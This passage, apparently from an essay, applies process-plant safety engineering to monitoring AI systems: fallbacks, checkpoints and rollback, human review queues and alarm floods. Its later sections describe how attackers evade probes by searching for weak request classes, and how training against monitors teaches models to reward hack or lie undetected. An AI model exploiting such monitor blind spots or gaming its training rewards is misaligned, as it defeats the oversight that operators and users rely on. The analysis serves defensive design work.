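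Anthropic originally made Fable 5's safeguard on frontier language model development invisible to users, but later replaced it with a visible fallback. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. But it called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". An invisible intervention is particularly bad after a false alarm, because the user may rely on a worse answer without knowing a better one was available.

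OpenAI holds flagged requests for another check. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a reply may take longer, and that it then continues if it is safe or may not appear at all. An earlier OpenAI notice let users retry with a faster, possibly less capable model. Temporarily holding a reply is reasonable for a chatbot, where a delay rarely causes harm, but the triage service could do this only with a strict time limit.

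In September 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT also moved some emotional or sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a separate safety model, which upset users who hadn't expected the change (Digitpatrox, *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*). The aim was more suitable behavior, so a merely weaker model would have been a poor fallback. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, describes rerouting in OpenAI's coding tool Codex and advises users who suspect a false alarm to check which model is answering.

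A tripped monitor can also affect far more than one reply. OpenAI warns developers that it may suspend access to some models if suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a set threshold. If the developer's organization attaches an identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may be able to suspend just one user. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organization, so a false alarm could cut off everyone who shares the account.

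The published error rates are too limited to show how well these systems work. Fable 5's launch figure of under 5% of sessions is not a false positive rate. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure covers only one known technique. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic says only that false positive rates were lowest for biology, reasoning extraction and frontier-model development as of September 2026. It charges for requests blocked before any output in those three categories but not in others, such as cybersecurity, where false positive rates were higher.

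The triggers also widen as models become more capable. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because of its stronger cybersecurity skills and accepted that this would block some harmless work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says the newest version still sends many flagged cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models. To show that such a system is safe, Anthropic would also have to publish the share of harmful requests the strong model still answers and how much the fallback model helps with the rest.

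### Stopping an agent halfway

Withholding an AI agent's next output doesn't undo what it has already done through tools. Suppose an agent is moving a company's staff to a new login system by disabling the old accounts, creating new ones and then copying the permissions across. If a probe stops the agent after the first step, nobody can log in, and if the alarm was false, stopping the agent caused the only harm.

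*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that robots also have no response that is safe in every situation. Stopping at once can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person. The right response depends on the task. For example, a robot carrying a load may need to lower it before switching off.

An operator can prepare for this by sorting an agent's actions according to what an alarm can still achieve afterwards:

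| Kind of action | Example | What the system can do after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | List the files in a folder | Stop, with nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Edit a file that has a saved version | Restore the saved version |
| Compensable | Book a refundable ticket | Cancel it, perhaps for a fee |
| Irreversible | Send an email or delete the only copy of a file | Nothing, so the check has to come first |

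The service can let the agent take reversible actions while a slower monitor is still checking them, but it has to hold every irreversible action until the check is finished. It can also make actions more reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a folder that it empties after a week. For the login system, it could create and test all the new accounts before it disables any old ones. Then the agent could stop at almost any point without locking anyone out.

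A robot's monitor has to raise the alarm early enough for the robot to reach its safe state. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a probe on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They counted a detection as early only if the alarm came no later than the failure. After an early alarm, the system can stop the robot or let an expert model take over.

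The alarm thresholds are set to limit both false alarms and missed early detections. On new kinds of task, the limit on false alarms held in only 40% to 86% of the runs in which it had been certified, compared with at most 21% for the other methods tested. The probe also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp, and steering based on its predictions improved task success in real-world experiments. Correction helped here too, but the robot still needs a safe way to stop if the steering fails.

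### Checkpoints and rollback

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the agent's conversation and of the files or data it is working on. *Rollback* restores that copy after an alarm. Without checkpoints, false alarms can greatly lengthen long tasks. If each command has a 1% chance of a false alarm and every alarm sends the agent back to the start, a task of 200 commands takes about 646 commands on average.

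Saving more often wastes less work after an alarm but costs more time in between. Let a be the chance of an alarm at each step, c the cost of a checkpoint measured in steps, and k the number of steps between checkpoints. An alarm wastes about k/2 steps, so the extra cost per step is roughly

c/k + ak/2

The expected extra work is lowest when the agent saves a checkpoint every k = √(2c/a) commands. If saving a checkpoint takes as much work as running one command, the agent should save about every 14 commands, and the 200-command task then takes as much work as about 230 commands. But this assumes that alarms are independent. If the subject of the task sets off the probe, the same alarm will return after every rollback, so the service needs a limit on retries and a fallback for when the agent reaches it.

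Rollback also fails if the checkpoint contains the fault. If an agent reads a false figure at step 10, saves at step 14 and triggers an alarm at step 20, returning to step 14 restores the false figure. The service has to keep older checkpoints and return to one saved before the fault, which requires at least a rough estimate of when the fault began.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested rollback on agents that gather facts with tools. The system returned each flagged run to its last fact-gathering step and reran it from there. This recovered 45% of the failures, compared with 16% for a control that sampled again. The overall success rate rose from 52% to 73%, using about one extra model call per run. Recovering 45% of the 48 failures in every 100 runs would add about 22 successes, close to the actual gain of 21, so rollback can't have turned many successes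 into failures.

One of these monitors was statistical and learned what healthy runs look like from the agent's visible steps. Another was an ordinary program that recomputed the agent's total from the tool results and confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Neither read activations. On the same runs, the program caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of the healthy ones. When Dubey moved the statistical monitor to a different language model without recalibrating it, it flagged 75% of healthy runs, so rolling back on those alarms would mostly have repeated good work.

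The agent is a poor substitute for such checks. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the tools of six models in 1,920 trials. The agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. Telling the agents to check each result didn't help.

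This suggests that a monitor that blocks a tool call should return a clear error to the agent. If it silently substitutes a harmless value, the agent may carry on without noticing. Even a clear error can be disruptive. When a tool disappeared, agents reached the same final state as in a fault-free run only 39.9% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time. After the fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials, depending on the condition.

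The faults in Kraishan's study never left the environment half changed, so the results don't show how well an agent recovers from an interrupted action. That case is harder for a service that halts agents, and an operator should test it by stopping the agent after each step of a typical task and inspecting what it leaves behind.

Dubey's result is the clearest case here against the strong form of the thesis. Suppose the program also checks reruns and works as well on them as on first attempts. Of 100 runs, 52 succeed on the first attempt, and the program flags 46 of the 48 failures. If the service refuses all 46, as it would under the strong form, it delivers 52 right answers and 2 wrong ones. If it first rolls them back and refuses only those flagged again, it delivers about 73 right answers and 3 wrong ones, or about 21 more right answers for one more error.

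The moderate form allows the rollback, because the program still withholds most of the runs that rollback fails to fix. But the assumption about reruns needs testing. Dubey found that the most effective instruction for a rerun named only the failed check, and an agent told which check it failed might learn to satisfy that check without getting the answer right. The method also needs a program that can verify the result, which exists for a sum of invoices but not for most medical advice. After rollback, about 24 of the 100 runs would still have no answer, and the service would have to tell the user so or find a person to finish them.

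## Sending flagged outputs to a human

In the triage service, a flagged reply goes to a nurse, who, unlike any automatic fallback, can phone the patient. To decide whether to call, the nurse needs the patient's message, the model's draft, the reason for the alarm and the deadline for replying. A score of 0.93 alone would be little help. Similarly, Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), expects every control-room alarm to have a defined response, and operators to have enough time to carry it out before the plant's condition gets worse (*Why is alarm management an issue?*).

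### Holding an output or reviewing it later

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners oversee AI agents by setting limits in advance, following the work as it happens or reviewing the result afterwards. Reviewing afterwards can lead to a correction, a suspended account or a better probe, but by then the patient has read the false reassurance. Only a hold, in which the service keeps back the reply or the agent's command until somebody approves it, can serve as a safe state.

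A hold also needs a rule for when the reviewer doesn't respond. If the service releases the draft after ten minutes, the monitor gives the patient no protection when the nurse is too busy to review it. If the service waits indefinitely, a patient with chest pain gets no reply. A better rule is to send a fixed message about calling a nurse or 911 when the deadline passes, much as a plant shuts down automatically when an operator hasn't dealt with an alarm in time.

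The automatic step matters because people often fail to respond correctly. HSE's *Control systems* typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails 1 time in 10 when called on to act, or 1 time in 100 at best. In the running case, reviewers who wrongly cleared 1 harmful request in 10 would release 9 of the 90 that the probe caught, as well as the 10 it missed.

### How many reviewers the alarms need

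At its loose setting, the running service's probe raises 10,089 alarms a day, nearly all of them false. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take about 504 hours, slightly more than 63 people could cover in eight-hour shifts without breaks. At the strict setting, the probe raises only 150 alarms a day, which one person could review in seven and a half hours, but it catches 50 harmful requests instead of 90.

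Having just enough staff also leads to long delays. If alarms arrive at random and review times vary around an average of s, the average time from alarm to decision with one reviewer is

s / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. Suppose the triage service always has one nurse on duty, and its probe has the same error rates as the running service's. With hazards in 6% of messages, the probe flags about 6.3% of them:

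| Messages per day | Alarms per day | Nurse busy | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 190 | 40% | 5 minutes |
| 6,000 | 380 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| 7,200 | 456 | 95% | 1 hour |
| 7,500 | 476 | 99% | more than 5 hours |

The last 4% of growth multiplies the delay by five. The nurse can't save up quiet minutes for later, and at 99% there is almost no free time to catch up after a busy hour.

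A large team that shares one queue suffers much less from random variation. In the running case, the alarms keep 21 people busy around the clock. The standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two and a half minutes before a review starts with 22 people on duty, and about 14 seconds with 25. The formula assumes that alarms arrive independently.

### When one cause triggers thousands of alarms

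Suppose a news report about a cyberattack prompts a wave of harmless questions, and 2,000 of them set off the probe within ten minutes. The 25 reviewers can handle about 8.3 alarms a minute, but 7 a minute still arrive from ordinary traffic. They would need about 25 hours to clear the extra 2,000, and 22 reviewers would need more than four days.

The total cost of waiting grows faster than the backlog. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate it for an expert who finishes one case per time step with probability μ. If each waiting case costs c per step and no new cases arrive, clearing a backlog of b costs

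c·b(b + 1) / (2μ)

Doubling a large backlog therefore makes it about four times as expensive.

Control room operators face the same problem, because one fault in a plant can set off hundreds of alarms. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales after a barrage of alarms that, according to HSE, had lasted five hours. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and that the screens gave no overview of the process. It also reports that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

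Two documents now set the usual limits on alarms. One is publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British guide. The other is the American standard ISA-18.2, whose international version is IEC 62682. The table combines their figures with those in CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), a report by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) on a fire that killed two workers in Ohio in 2022:

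| Situation | Alarms per operator in 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| EEMUA's target for normal operation | 1 |
| Running service, reviewer always busy | 3.3 |
| Alarm flood begins | more than 10 |
| "Hard to cope with" after an upset, according to EEMUA | 20 to 100 |
| Operator very likely to stop using the alarm system, according to EEMUA | more than 100 |
| Toledo console in the two hours before the fire | 24 to 281 |

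Plants often exceed the first target by a wide margin. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 900 to 2,000 in different industries. EEMUA's target would allow each reviewer in the running service 48 alarms per shift, so the service would need about 210 reviewers instead of 63. The comparison is a little unfair because plant operators also have to run the plant, while reviewers have no other job. But a reviewer who needs three minutes per case is overloaded at 4 alarms in 10 minutes, well below the rate that counts as a flood in a plant.

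At Toledo, an alarm for a high liquid level in a fuel gas drum sounded at 6:10 p.m. The plant counted on an operator's response to that alarm as a safeguard, but the operator didn't radio colleagues until 6:17, and 55 alarms sounded on the console in those seven minutes. The console had received 3,712 alarms in about 12 hours. The CSB concludes that a shutdown would probably have let the staff cope with the flood of alarms and identify the important actions.

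Long-run averages can hide a single flood of alarms. ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of the time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. The CSB points out that 1% of a month is about seven hours, which could all fall in one operator's shift. It has asked the standard's publisher to add limits for single floods, such as a maximum peak rate. An AI service's monthly average review time could hide a short overload in the same way.

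Grouping related alarms helps. In the 75 minutes before the Toledo fire, six alarms produced 47% of the alarm activity, and one of them sounded 22 times in a minute. The CSB concludes that the refinery could have suppressed many repeats, for example by requiring a signal to stay abnormal for a set time before the alarm sounds. An AI service could similarly combine alarms from one account or one widely shared prompt into a single case.

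Releasing a whole group because a sample looks harmless is riskier. If 4 of the 2,000 questions in the example are real attacks, a random sample of 50 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. The service should therefore refuse the excess or send it to a weaker model until the reviewers catch up. It should not let the queue grow, or release held replies to shorten it, because either would amount to keeping the unit running when it should be shut down.

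### How well people review AI agents

The best measurements of human review come from coding agents, which often ask their users to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

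In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a coding environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). A classifier that checks each action, which Claude Code now uses by default on several plans, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

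Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than real users, and they also had a coding task to finish, unlike a nurse whose job is to review messages. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for professional reviewers, but the decline over a session should concern anyone who has to review 160 cases in a shift.

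By the same figures, the testers would have added little as a second check. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI system that catches 60% together miss only 8%, which is true if their errors are independent. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring both to approve would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

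Automation bias, a known weakness of human monitoring, may contribute. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who oversaw an agent often remained highly confident after missing a defect that produced no visible error. A visible failure made them more careful, but apparently not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came immediately after the failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that one visible failure won't keep reviewers alert for a whole shift.

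The other weakness is the *vigilance decrement*. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes the research on humans, which shows that people detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. In the running case, a reviewer who handles 160 alarms in a shift sees one or two real attacks. A reviewer who cleared every alarm unread would be right 99.1% of the time, so accuracy is a useless measure of reviewers' work. The operator can instead insert known harmful examples into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

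That count also determines whether review is worth its cost. Suppose three minutes of a reviewer's time costs $1.50 and, as before, a harmful reply does $1,000 of damage. Since 0.9% of the alarms are real, the expected harm per alarm is about $8.90. A reviewer who catches 90% of the real attacks prevents $8.00 of that. One who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, prevents $1.20, which is less than the review costs. Review breaks even when the reviewer catches about 17% of real attacks, not counting the harm that delays do to legitimate users. In the triage service, by contrast, 85% of the alarms the nurse reviews would be real.

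People who face too many approval requests also switch them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), failures of user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the approval was automatic. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

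Asking people to set their own rules in advance may not solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who judged each action as it came up approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. Participants who had first written a permission policy approved 67% of the excessive actions that their policy referred back to them. The two groups judged different mixes of actions, so the gap doesn't show that writing a policy made people less careful. Even 40% would be far too high for a safety system that relied on these approvals alone.

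Claude Code's current design sends fewer cases to people. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The sessions with the most blocks therefore go to human reviewers, who did much worse in the experiment. A user who has just seen three blocks may read the next request more carefully, but *Looks Fine to Me* gives reason to doubt that this would last.

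### Deferring only when a person will do better

*Learning to defer* is a family of methods that decide which cases an AI system should handle and which it should send to a person. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) explains that most of this work considers one model and one person and learns the rule in advance from labelled cases and past human decisions. The basic comparison is simple. Let m be the probability that the model is right about a case, q the probability that the person is right, C the cost of an error and c the cost of review. Deferring pays when

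(q − m)·C > c

Suppose an error costs $100 and a review costs $5. If the model has a 70% chance of being right about a rash and the nurse has a 95% chance, deferring to the nurse saves $25 in expected errors, which is more than the review costs. If both have a 60% chance of being right about a rare drug interaction, deferring saves nothing, even though the model is less reliable there than on the rash. A system that measures only the model's uncertainty would send both cases to the nurse. The second should go to a pharmacist, or the service should refuse it.

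A better signal for choosing which cases to send to people leaves them fewer to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

The cost of review isn't fixed, because every case that joins a queue delays the cases behind it. Saketos and colleagues include this delay. If M is the full cost of adding a case to the current queue, their best rule defers when the model's chance of being right is below

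1 − M/C

If an error costs $100 and the queue is short, the cost of sending an answer to a human (M) might be $5, and the system would defer any answer with less than a 95% chance of being right. With a long backlog, M might rise to $40, and the threshold would fall to 60%. When the queue is full, the system can't defer and delivers the model's answer.

That rule minimizes average loss, but a safety system needs to do the opposite when the queue is full. Saketos and colleagues allow the system only to deliver the answer or defer it. A monitored service can also refuse or use another automatic fallback, and it should do so for flagged cases that the reviewers can't reach in time.

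The system also has to learn how reliable the model is, and it finds out whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If the first few answers of some kind happen to be right, it may stop deferring them and never discover that many later ones are wrong. The method that Saketos and colleagues propose guards against this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy. When all n reviewed answers at a given confidence level were right, the estimate is

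e^(−φ/n)

where φ is about 13.2 for a run of 50,000 time steps. After 5 right answers out of 5, the system assumes an accuracy of only 7%. After 100 out of 100, it assumes 88%. If the threshold stayed at 95%, it would need about 258 right answers in a row before it stopped deferring. Such caution gives good protection against early luck but takes a lot of the experts' time.

Saketos and colleagues also assume that the experts are always right, which is hard to accept given the experiments on coding agents. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead lets a person's accuracy vary with how much work they have already done, and sets upper and lower limits on that work. In the comparison above, q would then fall during a shift, so a case worth sending for review in the morning might be better sent to a fallback by evening.

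### Adding information or recording consent

A reviewer adds information by knowing or finding out something unavailable to the model and the probe. The nurse can ask whether the patient is short of breath. A security team can check whether a company has authorized a penetration test. A contractor who spends three minutes reading only the text given to the probe may still notice an error, but the operator has to show this with measurements.

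The person reviewing a permission request is usually the one who gave the agent its task. They know what they wanted, so their approval is good evidence that the action matches the task. It is weak evidence that the action is safe, especially if the request shows only a command. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users surely reject some plans as a matter of taste, but the gap may also arise because they can judge whether a plan fits what they wanted more easily than whether a command is safe.

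*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests explain an action's consequences more clearly and show whether the user can reverse the action. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A service that stops asking after 50 quick approvals could therefore be relying on approvals the user gave without reading the requests.

The user's approval doesn't protect against misuse, because someone who asks an agent to write malware will approve every step. The reviewer then has to be someone other than the user, with the authority to refuse and enough time to read the case.

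## Evasion of the probe

In Goteti's pressure-vessel example, the control valve sticks open equally often whether the trip threshold is 3.75 or 3.9 bar, and whether the transmitter works or has frozen. Engineers can therefore multiply the rate at which control fails by the probability that the trip fails. This calculation assumes that the layers are independent and that the hazard does not depend on how the detector works. Someone who wants malware from a language model can break the second assumption by looking for a request that the probe doesn't flag.

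### What an average miss rate hides

The running service's probe misses 10 of the 100 harmful requests it receives each day. Suppose 10 of the 100 belong to a class that the probe misses 90% of the time. It then misses 9 of those and only 1 of the other 90. If q is the share of harmful requests in each class and m is the miss rate there, then

average miss rate = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ = 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 1.1% = 10%

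Testers measure the m values, but the q values come from whatever examples they happened to collect. In live use, attackers choose them. As more attackers find the weak class, the miss rate climbs although the probe hasn't changed:

| Share of the other attackers who switch to the weak class | Harmful requests missed per day |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 10% | 18 |
| 50% | 50 |
| All | 90 |

If attackers can find the class of attack that the probe misses most often, the operator should plan for the miss rate in that class, not the average. Miss rates can vary widely between classes. In the Gemini study, the selected probe missed 9% of short attacks but 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. Nobody can list every class in advance, so the worst case may be worse than anything a test finds.

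An operator can estimate the probability of an attack, but has to revise the estimate whenever the detector changes, because attackers, unlike a stuck valve, respond to the detector. Some risk analysts see no special problem here. Brown and Cox (2011) quote a claim from work on terrorism that judging the probability of an attack involves "no fundamental difference" from judging that of a natural or engineering hazard.

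### Traffic that changes and users who search

A probe can miss cases even when no one is trying to evade it, for example when it was trained on short prompts and is then used on long ones. New labelled examples can fix this, and the traffic won't change in response to the fix.

Some users will react to the probe by searching for inputs that pass it. Research has shown that people and trained models can evade activation probes. Repeated attempts improve the odds even if the attacker learns nothing from them. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of ten would pass about 65% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer.

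Kramár and colleagues conclude that their improvements do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and cite work arguing that doing so is extremely difficult, if not impossible. In their results, catching more attacks also meant more false alarms. The probe that missed the fewest story attacks (about 4%) flagged 44% of long harmless prompts and 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which is too much ordinary traffic for any operator to refuse.

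### Training that rewards unflagged outputs

A model can also learn to evade a probe during training if the training rewards outputs that the probe doesn't flag. The model doesn't have to intend this, because training strengthens whatever earned a high reward, which can include faults the probe missed.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on coding problems whose scoring had a loophole. A solution that used the loophole earned 3.5 points without solving anything, and a monitor's alarm cost 3 points. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating, a cheating answer earns on average

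3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 points for code that runs and another 3 if it is correct, which happened about 35% of the time. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, the average is

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty earns more points. But if the model comes across a form of cheating that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, that form earns 3.2 points, and training will favor it. The weak class from the earlier table has the same effect here, even though no one is looking for it.

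Wong and colleagues compared real monitors with simulated ones that made errors at random. The simulated monitors, at 70% and 90% accuracy, did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Most runs with the real monitors still ended in cheating. Random errors resemble hardware failures in a plant because they have no pattern to exploit, but a model can learn during training to exploit the patterns in a real monitor's errors.

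The result comes from one small model and tasks with known loopholes, and it doesn't mean that training against a monitor always fails. After Wong and colleagues improved the monitors and made the training problems easier, cheating in a medical-advice task fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, a better text monitor eliminated cheating, but the probe barely helped.

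Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found a similar split. They used a probe to help label training data for Llama 3.1 8B, and made an undetected lie worth more than the truth. When the model could try out its own answers during training, how often it ended up lying depended on how many lies the probe caught. Lies made up 8% of the trained model's answers when the probe caught 95% of lies, and 93% when it caught 57%.

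At realistic detection rates, models trained only on prepared answers lied less than 25% of the time. Tying the model closely to an honest earlier version also reduced lying. Many of the lies the probe missed still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) describes deliberately using probes as the training reward to reduce hallucinations. In a test, its intervention system fixed 22% of the hallucinations and correctly retracted another 36%. Gemini graded those results, so they are better evidence than a falling probe score would be. A blanket ban on training with probes would rule out work like this.

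### Four defenses and one objection

Raising the cost of evasion is often enough to deter an attacker, though the usual objection to any defense is that it does nothing more. If each attempt costs $5 and one in ten succeeds, a success costs $50 on average. A defense that cuts the success rate to one in a thousand raises that to $5,000, and anyone who expects to gain $1,000 will give up. A government laboratory seeking a weapon design will not, so the objection is serious wherever a single success could be catastrophic.

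The objection is weakest against keeping the deployed probe out of the training objective, because doing so removes a source of misses rather than making evasion harder. A developer can still train with other probes and keep the deployed one as a check, but the separation has to be strict. In the procedure that Cundy and Gleave studied, an alarm only sends an answer to a more careful reviewer. Even that can reward the model for evading the probe, because lies that don't set off the alarm never reach the reviewer. Choosing the model version that sets off the fewest alarms would be a milder form of the same mistake.

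Wong and colleagues also tried removing flagged outputs from training instead of penalizing them. When a probe flagged the outputs, this stopped the model's activations from shifting away from what the probe could detect, but some runs still learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed.

Detectors that fail differently change which class is the weakest. Suppose either a probe or a text monitor can trip the system, and their errors are independent within each class:

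| Class of request | Missed by probe | Missed by text monitor | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 16% |

Attackers who have to get past both detectors would move to class C, where neither detector is at its worst. Their success rate still falls from 90% to 16%. This defense only makes evasion harder, and it helps less if one change to a request weakens both detectors.

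Keeping a monitor out of training does not fully protect it. In three of the runs by Wong and colleagues, the text monitor used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, and three other text monitors that the model had never trained against lost 30% to 34%. These estimates are rough, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger or better-prompted monitors might have stayed accurate. All four monitors were language models reading the same text, so the result doesn't show whether a separate probe would also have failed.

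Responding to patterns across an account makes it harder to search for requests that evade the probe. Kramár and colleagues mention user-level strategies as a supplement to probes. Suppose the service suspends an account at its third alarm. An attacker whose requests each have a 10% chance of passing gets at least one harmful reply from 27% of accounts, and needs about four accounts on average for the first success. An attacker who already knows the weak class gets about 27 harmful replies before the third alarm. The rule therefore hinders the search but works poorly against someone who has finished searching or bought the result from somebody else.

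It also needs few false alarms. At the loose setting, with a false positive rate of 1%, about 8% of legitimate users who send 100 requests would reach three alarms. At the strict setting, almost none would if false alarms were independent. A security professional's false alarms aren't independent, so a third alarm is a better reason for human review of the account than for automatic suspension.

Limiting the damage from each missed case works however clever the attacker is. Suppose the service runs agents and each miss does $1,000 of damage, so ten misses a day cost $10,000. If ordinary code outside the model caps the damage at $50 per miss, for example with a spending limit, even 90 misses a day cost only $4,500. The cap has to cover a whole account, or an attacker can spread one large theft over many small requests. It can't help when the information itself is harmful, because nobody can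 limit what a reader does with a working recipe for a pathogen.

### Security assessment in process plants

Functional-safety engineers have also had to deal with deliberate attacks. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* explains that malicious interference can create a hazard, make a known one more frequent or disable the safety function. More frequent hazards can also invalidate a safety analysis that was correct when written. In an AI service, one request can both create the need for protection and evade it.

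The clearest case is a 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers got into the plant's safety system and installed malware that gave them control of its shutdown equipment. The plant moved to its safe state only because bugs in the malware led several safety controllers to detect an anomaly. The investigation of that shutdown uncovered the attack. The attackers later broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

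IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment of the safety system since 2016. The plant has to describe the equipment covered, the threats, their likelihood and consequences, and the measures against them. A separate clause requires a design with "the necessary resilience against the identified security risks". In *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, the consultants Cusimano and Gale (2018) explain that the standard previously concentrated on random and systematic failures, so even a system with a safety integrity level could be open to attack. They also point out that there is no frequency database for cyber events. Assessors instead rank threats against each other, and a ranking can't be used as a factor in a product like Goteti's.

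The general standard, IEC 61508, is less demanding. Its 2010 edition requires engineers to consider malevolent action when they identify hazards, and to analyze reasonably foreseeable security threats. The draft of the next edition, outlined in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, keeps this approach and leaves detailed security requirements to other standards. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* argues that neither standard would eliminate the weaknesses that investigators had already found in nuclear plants, such as default passwords and undocumented internet connections. Britain's regulator, HSE, goes further in its guidance, and its *Cyber security* treats the subject as part of a plant's overall safety.

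AI operators can copy the requirement for an assessment, but they can't fully copy the main defense, which is isolation. The FBI recommends that safety systems always run on isolated networks. An operator can isolate a probe's weights, its threshold and the code that acts on its score, but not the requests the probe reads, which the attacker writes. A plant's attackers had to break in before they could influence the safety system, while any customer of an AI service can influence the probe with every message. A probe's design basis should therefore include resistance to hostile input. "Harmful cybersecurity requests" is incomplete as a design basis because it doesn't state how hard the sender is assumed to try to evade the probe.

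### Whether repair would do any better

If an attack evades the probe, no response that depends on the probe's alarm will start. This is why refusing and rewriting left the same share of attacks successful in the experiment by Guan and colleagues. Steering that waits for the alarm would miss those attacks too. Evasion is therefore an argument against relying on one probe, whatever the response to its alarm, and gives no reason to prefer in-place correction to a trip.

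Corrections that run all the time can also act on requests the probe misses. If the floor on activations that Lu and colleagues tested worked as well on those requests as it did on their prompts, it would cut harmful replies from 90 a day to about 36. Nobody has shown that it would, and attackers could adapt to the floor too. But the possible reduction is another reason to prefer the moderate form of the thesis to the strong one.

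An attacker who receives a refusal also knows that the request failed, but may not notice a quiet correction. Quiet corrections would therefore slow the attacker's search, but they have the same drawback for legitimate users as the invisible safeguard that Anthropic replaced in Fable 5.

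## Specifying and testing a complete monitoring design

Before engineers choose a sensor or valve for a trip, they write a *safety requirements specification*, which records what the trip must do and how reliably. The 2003 guidance reissued by the Bureau of Indian Standards lists what belongs in the specification, including the measurement used to detect the hazard and the rules for bypassing and restarting the equipment.

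The guidance requires detail. "Shut off the steam" is usually too vague, because one process may be safe if the flow falls below 10% within a minute, while another needs a tight seal within seconds. "Refuse harmful requests" is just as vague, because it doesn't specify whether the user may see the first sentence of the reply, or whether a command an agent has already queued will still run.

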